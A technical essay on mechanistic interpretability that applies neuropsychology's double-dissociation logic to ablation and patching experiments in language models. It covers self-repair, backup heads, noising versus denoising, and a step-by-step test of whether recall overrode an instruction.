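Neuropsychologists also try to infer processes from damage, and one of their main tools is the double dissociation, in which one patient performs normally on task I but poorly on task II, and another patient shows the reverse. The first patient alone would be weaker evidence, because task II may be harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced it in 1955 and also required the two patients to have damage in different places.

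Reading aloud involves two processes that resemble recall and copying. A reader has to know how to pronounce "pint", because the usual rules would make it rhyme with "mint". An invented word such as "slint" has to be worked out from its letters. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a patient who read every regular word and invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. The dual-route model explains these cases by proposing that one route looks up stored pronunciations and another applies rules.

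There are competing explanations. Davies describes a 1996 network that used a single pathway from spelling to sound. After training on 2,998 words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including the irregular ones, and read invented words about as well as healthy adults. Its designers still proposed a second route, through meaning, which shares the work on irregular words and so may leave the direct pathway less able to read them alone. Both explanations therefore include two routes, but they divide the work differently.

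Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract words in a network with no separate component for either task. One patient had read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, and another had read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Some researchers had concluded from such cases that the brain handles the two kinds of word in separate modules.

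Plaut's network learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract. It converted a word's spelling into features representing its meaning, and then converted those features into sound. Clean-up units read the features and adjusted them repeatedly until they settled. All of these connections took part in reading both kinds of word. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections that carry the spelling forward, the network lost many abstract words and kept more of the concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it lost more of the concrete words.

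The two results have a common explanation. The forward connections produce a rough version of the meaning, which the clean-up units refine. Concrete words have more features than abstract words, so training makes clean-up stronger for them, and it can correct a poor first version. Abstract words depend more on an accurate first version. The damage therefore shows that the two stages contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, although neither stage is a module for one kind.

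Bullinaria replies that this is largely a dispute about terminology, because the two damaged sites do contribute differently and the only disagreement is whether to call them modules. He is right that the network is not uniform, but whether the sites are separate modules matters for the competition account, which posits one process for memory answers and another for context answers. Opposite deficits could instead come from successive stages of one process, such as proposing candidates and then suppressing some of them.

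Bullinaria's own simulations suggest that double dissociations do not arise easily in a network that uses all its units for both processes. He produced one only by making irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, to balance frequency against regularity, and by choosing particular kinds and amounts of damage. He also warns that a single unit can act as a module in small networks. A strong double dissociation in a large model would therefore be good evidence of some specialisation, even if it didn't show what the specialised parts do.

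### Damage of different degrees, and chance

Some apparent double dissociations arise because one patient has more damage than the other. Suppose a single system supports both copying and recall. Light damage reduces copying to 95% and recall to 70%, while heavy damage reduces them to 20% and 40%. The lightly damaged system copies better than it recalls, and the heavily damaged one recalls better than it copies, but only because the two abilities decline at different rates. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this a resource artefact. To rule it out, each patient has to outperform the other on a different task. The same caution applies to pruning, where researchers may remove different numbers of heads or scale them by different factors.

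Chance can also produce a double dissociation if researchers examine enough cases. Davies reports an experiment in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, made 13,720 copies, and removed a random 1% of the connections from each. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies kept the regular verbs but lost the irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. Davies puts the chance of a random pair of copies forming a double dissociation at about 1.3 in a million. But a researcher who searched all 13,720 copies for the most striking contrast would find such a pair.

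A search of every head in a model for those that most favour memory or context may pick out some that stand out only by chance in the prompts used. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their two selected heads on a much larger set of prompts, but this doesn't show that the heads belong to two distinct processes.

Jin and colleagues' pruning changed the balance between context and memory answers in both directions, but pruning results on conflict prompts do not show a double dissociation. When nearly every answer is either Google or Apple, fewer context answers mean more memory answers, so the two scores amount to one, whereas a patient's scores on two reading tasks can fall independently. For a double dissociation, removing the context heads would have to impair copying while leaving recall intact on prompts with no conflict, and removing the memory heads would have to do the reverse.

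Self-repair would weaken neuropsychologists' assumption that brain damage can remove parts of the mental system but not add new ones, and that the undamaged parts otherwise work as before. Davies notes that a patient who finds a way around a deficit need not violate this assumption, because the workaround may only make new use of intact parts. An ablation likewise adds no new heads to a model. But if the remaining heads change their outputs, the damaged model differs from the intact one by more than the missing part.

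Davies does not conclude that double dissociations are worthless. No one can deduce separate modules from them, but they can make one theory more probable than another. For a theory with two processes and a theory with one,

odds after the result = odds before the result × (probability of the result given two processes ÷ probability given one).

If the result is four times as probable under the theory with two processes as under its rival, it multiplies the odds of the two-process theory by four. In the iPhone example, the lone-head and switching-head accounts both predict a change from a lead of 2 for Google to a lead of 3 for Apple. The ratio of the probabilities is therefore 1, and the ablation doesn't favor either account, however large the change in the answer. It does count against the backed-up-head account, which predicts that Google will still win.

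### From redundancy to no distinct processes

A sceptic might draw the more radical conclusion from self-repair that memory and context are not distinct processes inside the model. If other components can do most of what any memory head or context head does, the model does not need any particular one of them, and the sceptic would argue that a process that does not need any particular part is not a distinct thing. On this view, saying that memory and context compete would only describe which answer the model gives.

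The argument is weakest where it moves from the parts to the process. In the backed-up arrangement, the model copies Google from the prompt both before and after the ablation, but a different head does the copying afterward. This refutes the claim that the original head is the context process, but not the claim that the model has one. Redundancy therefore casts more doubt on claims about where a process is located than on claims that it exists. Parts may also be necessary together even when the model can do without any one of them, since removing both heads would make the model answer Apple.

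Researchers can call a component a backup only if they can identify the function it backs up. Wang and colleagues, for example, already knew what name movers do when they called certain heads backup name movers. Those backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, which would be surprising in a model without distinguishable functions.

But this reply applies to only some kinds of self-repair. Rescaling and weaker erasure can restore part of an answer's logit without copying a name or recalling a fact. Such repair isn't evidence that the model has a second way to perform the function, so it supports neither the sceptic nor the reply.

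Defenders of ablation can also point out that repair is usually partial. McGrath and colleagues concluded that ablation studies could still be automated, because the unrepaired part of the loss provides a signal. If repair always made up the same share of a loss, it would not change the order of importance. With 70% repair on both sides, removing 5 logits of support for Google would lower its logit by 1.5, and removing 3 logits of support for Apple would lower its logit by 0.9, so context would still look stronger.

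Unequal repair can reverse that order. Suppose the context head writes 5 logits for Google and has a backup that restores 4 of them, while a single memory head writes 3 logits for Apple and has no backup. Removing the context head lowers Google's logit by 1, and removing the memory head lowers Apple's by 3. Memory then appears three times as strong as context, although context contributes more and determines the answer. Overcorrection, which Rushing and Nanda observed, would distort the comparison further. If the backup wrote 5.5 logits instead of 4, removing the context head would raise Google's logit, and the head would appear to have been supporting memory.

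Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, so a search that misses redundant components would have systematic omissions. Some researchers may accept missing a few of these components to keep the search manageable, but the omissions are a real concern when comparing memory with context. Pandere and colleagues changed many more answers by suppressing five context heads than by suppressing five memory heads. The context heads may matter more, but the same difference would appear if recall were spread over more components or had better backups.

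The sceptic can also object that if different heads carry the context process on every prompt, and others replace them after each ablation, "the context process" may refer only to whatever made the model give the answer stated in the prompt. "The context process won" would then mean the same as "the model gave the answer stated in the prompt" and could not explain why it did. For the claim to be an explanation, something about the process has to stay the same while the heads vary, and researchers have to be able to recognise it without first looking at the model's answer.

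Copying in GPT-2 small largely meets this condition. Whether the word is Mary or Google, the main heads and several of their backups attend to it in the prompt and raise its logit. Researchers can check this from the heads' attention and weights. The evidence for a distinct memory process in the same model is weaker. The two heads that Ortu and colleagues linked to factual recall mainly suppress copying, and research on other models suggests that support for a fact comes from many heads and MLP layers. Recall can be spread out and still be a real process, but it is then harder to say which parts would have to fail for recall to fail.

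Two real processes may also overlap. Davies lists several possibilities between complete separation and a single system. For example, two tasks may share some modules while each has others of its own, or both may use every module but depend on them to different degrees. A model could thus copy and recall in recognisably different ways, with both processes passing through something like the switching head. Removing that head would change the answer but would not show whether copying or recall had sent the head the stronger signal.

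## Ablation designs that allow for compensation

An ordinary ablation lets every later component respond, so it measures the loss that remains after the model compensates. Experimenters can instead hold some components at the outputs they had before the ablation, and what the result measures depends on which components they hold fixed.

| Held fixed during the ablation | What the result measures | What it misses |
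|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The loss left after compensation | Whatever backups restore |
| The final scale factor | The same loss without rescaling | Compensation by heads and MLP layers |
| Known backups | The loss without those backups' help | Backups missing from the list |
| All later components and the scale factor | What the component itself writes to the logits | Its effects through other components |
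| Everything outside one path | What the component sends along that path | Signals that take another route |

Freezing the scale factor prevents repair by rescaling, which is the only kind of repair possible after a last-layer head in Pythia is removed. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one such head in Pythia-160M, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been supporting that token. If they had frozen the scale factor, the logit would have fallen by exactly the head's direct effect.

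Freezing all later components removes all self-repair, but it also hides the effect of any head that works through others. For example, the two early heads that each mark the stated answer for a later head have no direct effect, even though the answer depends on them. The frozen components also keep the outputs they had before the head was ablated, so the final residual stream may combine outputs that no prompt would produce together. The two-run method of Li and colleagues is less restrictive because it fixes only what the experimenter adds, so backups can still respond.

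Path patching, like Gupta and colleagues' path cut, changes a component's output only where it enters one chosen later component or the final logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use it to separate two arrangements that ordinary ablation cannot distinguish. Suppose ablating a memory head changes Google's logit. The head may act only through a context head, by weakening that head's output. Or it may affect the logit directly, while the context head takes its output as input and amplifies or partly cancels it. Patching only the memory head's direct path to the logits changes the logit only in the second arrangement. The method can therefore test whether one supposed process acts on the other. It fails when the signal passes through another component on the way, as it does from the name movers through head 10.7 to head 11.10.

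### Removing a component and restoring it

Researchers can also restore a component instead of removing it. Both experiments use a clean prompt, which produces the answer of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. To remove a component, researchers run the clean prompt but replace the component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. To restore it, they run the corrupted prompt and insert its output from the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call removal noising and restoration denoising, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

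The two early heads, A and B, each mark Google as the stated answer for a later head. They form an OR gate because the later head needs only one mark. In an AND gate, it would need both.

| Run | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Google | Google |
| Clean, A or B removed | Google | Not Google |
| Corrupted | Not Google | Not Google |
| Corrupted, A or B restored | Google | Not Google |

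Restoration detects both heads under the OR gate but neither under the AND gate, where one restored mark has no effect without the other. Removal gives the opposite result in each case.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but this analogy works only for backups that are already active in the clean run. If a backup writes nothing in that run, inserting its clean output into the corrupted run has no effect. To find such a backup, an experimenter has to remove the head it backs up, as in conditional co-ablation.

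Restoring a late component can also make it look more important than it is. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, an attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's clean output already reflects the information the head carried.

Both experiments detect only what differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt names a different company, patching finds components that carry the company's name but not those that respond to the word "Redefine", which is the same in both prompts.

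### The interaction between a component and the rest

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that removal and restoration differ by a quantity researchers can measure:

effect of removal = effect of restoration + interaction.

The interaction is the part of a component's effect that depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. If writing Google counts as 1, removing head A from the OR gate has an effect of 0 and restoring it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. For the AND gate, the interaction is +1.

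In the name task in GPT-2 small, restoring name mover 9.9 raises the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it lowers the margin by only 0.294, because the interaction is −2.281, and the head ranks twelfth by removal. The four backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by removal. By contrast, all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one does by restoration.

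A negative interaction does not identify which components a head backs up. Three of those four backups, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had about the same removal effect with or without the name movers. Head 10.2 has an interaction near zero, yet its removal effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers. The interaction describes a head's relation to the rest of the model as a whole, so it can average out the head's dependence on one particular group.

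The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects how well rankings by removal and restoration agree. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rankings had a correlation of 0.919 in GPT-2 small. With three unrelated names, it fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. They show that the interaction shrinks when changing the prompt has only a small effect on the component or on the rest of the model. Similar prompts therefore give more consistent rankings, but these can still miss relevant components. With swapped names, a ranking by removal leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, because both prompts still contain a repeated name for them to detect.

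Interactions between heads also complicate the removal of whole sets. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads' outputs lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact. Once the circuit's outputs had been replaced, however, those 118 heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so replacing their outputs too raised the margin by 1.08. These measurements are a precedent for the pattern in Gemma-2B, where removing ten heads helped the trained answer less than removing three.

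Some questions still require removing components jointly. Gong and colleagues proved this for dormant backups, and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) extends it to any two components whose effect appears only when both change. Testing every pair among the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B would take 73,536 joint ablations, and testing every set of three would take many more, so in practice researchers have to guess which sets to try.

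### What to put in a component's place

An ablation can do harm by removing information about the prompt, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls deletion, or by inserting something misleading in its place, which it calls spoofing.

Optimal ablation limits spoofing through its choice of the constant *a* that replaces the component's output:

*a*\* = the *a* that minimises the average loss between ablated and intact predictions.

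A constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so deletion is complete. Any extra loss under zero, mean or ordinary resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. The table gives results for attention heads and MLP layers in the name task. Its last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from matched prompts that differ only in the names.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt ablation |
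|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, most of the damage from a typical zero ablation does not come from lost information. But optimal ablation does not control for self-repair, and may even increase it. The search favours any constant that helps the rest of the model compensate, including one that activates a backup component. A small loss may therefore mean either that the ablated component carried little information or that the model replaced it well.

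The same choice affects where factual recall seems to happen. Researchers often corrupt the subject of a fact, such as "Eiffel Tower", and restore layers until the right answer returns. In GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject with random noise made recall look spread out, and restoring any five neighbouring attention layers at the last position recovered at most 20.2%. Replacing the subject with an optimal constant made recall look concentrated. Restoring layers 30 to 34 then recovered 42.6%, while average recovery for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

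A component can also matter without carrying anything specific to the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B as it answered multiple-choice questions about capitals. The correct answer's margin fell by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the margin. These neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so they could not have carried the information about which capital to choose. Zero ablation alone would have made them appear to store facts.

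### Patching a direction inside a component

Some researchers patch a single direction in the model's internal state instead of a whole component. They train the direction so that swapping the state's value along it between two prompts also swaps the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can create a signal the model does not normally use.

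Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output is always x. The first value has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter patches in the state from an input of 5 along a direction that mixes the first two values equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Neither of the first two values normally carries the input to the output, but the patch uses the variation in the first to make the second nonzero, which changes the output.

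In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in MLP layer 8 to carry the order of the two names. Swapping the activation along this direction reduced the margin by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, and swapping the layer's entire activation increased the margin by 8%. By contrast, swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the margin by 140.7%. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, and 123.6% when they swapped the whole stream.

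Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good explanations. In the small network, the third hidden value does carry the input, but removing the part of that direction that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion. They add that the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training and testing each direction on a single pair of facts.

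The first objection is right about the test, and Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of axes. But they also tested the name-order direction on new names and sentences, and they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers. Random weights hold nothing the model learned, so a successful patch there is poor evidence of a learned representation.

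*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a better comparison, between the effect of swapping part of a state and the effect of swapping all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the MLP layer above, the direction's effect was 46.7% and the whole layer's was −8%, which implies that the rest contributed roughly −55%. Training a direction to have a larger effect will tend to find such parts. Across 14 models, when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training target, the effect of a learned direction in the last state before the output fell from far above the whole state's effect to close to it.

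So a learned "memory direction" that flips more answers than swapping the whole state does not isolate memory any better. The whole-state swap is the safer reference, although later layers can compensate for it, as they can for any intervention.

### Several circuits for the same answer

Even a well-designed experiment may find only one of several sets of components that would have passed its tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested every candidate explanation of some very small networks. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

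Yavuz found something similar in pre-trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they take when the model is asked only for the main character. This made the model prefer the first step's answer, such as Simba, on 28 of 32 questions, while random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer.

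Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with larger leads. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, but the pattern makes sense because a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. Conflict prompts often produce small leads, so when a set of "memory heads" flips the answer on them, many other sets may flip it equally well.

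Different circuits can carry out the same process. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that the name task yields systematically different circuits for different sentence templates, but also that models reuse components across tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses a case in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, but found that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same job, for example by checking how each responds to new prompts.

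### Testing a claim that memory overrode an instruction

Suppose a model is told to end a quote with "heavy" but completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder". Its logits are 14 for "fonder" and 12 for "heavy". A researcher has used other prompts to choose a set of memory heads and a set of instruction heads. Removing the memory heads puts the logit for "heavy" 2 above the logit for "fonder". The following steps test whether two processes were competing.

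1. Measure direct and total effects on each word separately. The lead has changed by 4 logits. If the memory heads wrote about 4 logits of "fonder", and "fonder" falls when they are removed, the result supports a process that recalls the proverb. If they wrote no "fonder" and lowered "heavy" by 4, they are suppressors and the result counts against the claim. The researcher should restore the heads as well as remove them, because removal alone can miss redundant ones.

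2. Search for backups on both sides. After removing each list of heads, record how much every later component's contribution to the two words has changed. In the name task, Gong and colleagues found that this simple comparison ranked the known backups slightly better than conditional co-ablation did, though it resembles the method that first identified them. Two processes should have separate backups, some that recall "fonder" and others that respond to the instruction. If the same heads replace both lists, the case for separate processes is weaker. To compare the strength of the two sides, remove each list together with its backups.

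3. Make the instruction agree with memory by asking for a quote that ends in "fonder", as in the true-statement test. Removing real memory heads should now weaken "fonder". If it strengthens "fonder", the heads suppress whatever word the prompt requests. The strongest support would come from a model that still answers "fonder" after losing either list but not after losing both.

4. Vary the wording. Move and rephrase the instruction, and replace "heavy" with a description such as "a word for something that weighs a lot", which the model cannot copy. Heads that stay on the same side throughout support two processes. If the instruction heads matter only when "heavy" appears in the prompt, they copy a word and do not follow an instruction. Heads that change sides could belong to a single process that serves either answer.

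5. Compare the lists with random sets from the same layers that disturb the output equally. If these sets flip the answer as often, the original result reflects general damage. Then give the memory heads their outputs from other familiar proverbs. A head that recalls this proverb should stop supporting "fonder". If nothing changes, the head supplies something generic, like the neurons in Yavuz's questions about capitals.

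6. Vary the strength of the intervention, as Ahmad and colleagues do with their dose scale, and examine each prompt separately. As the researcher turns the memory heads down, two independent processes would show a steady fall in "fonder" and no change in what the instruction heads write. A sudden rise in "heavy" contributions would point to a backup or a switch. A gradual rise would show that the two sides are connected, which could mean that memory actively inhibits the instruction. To find out, weaken the copying of "heavy" while leaving recall alone. If the suppression of "heavy" weakens too, it is feedback on copying and counts against the claim. If it stays the same, and varies only with how strongly the model recalls the proverb, then memory did override the instruction in the full sense of the word.
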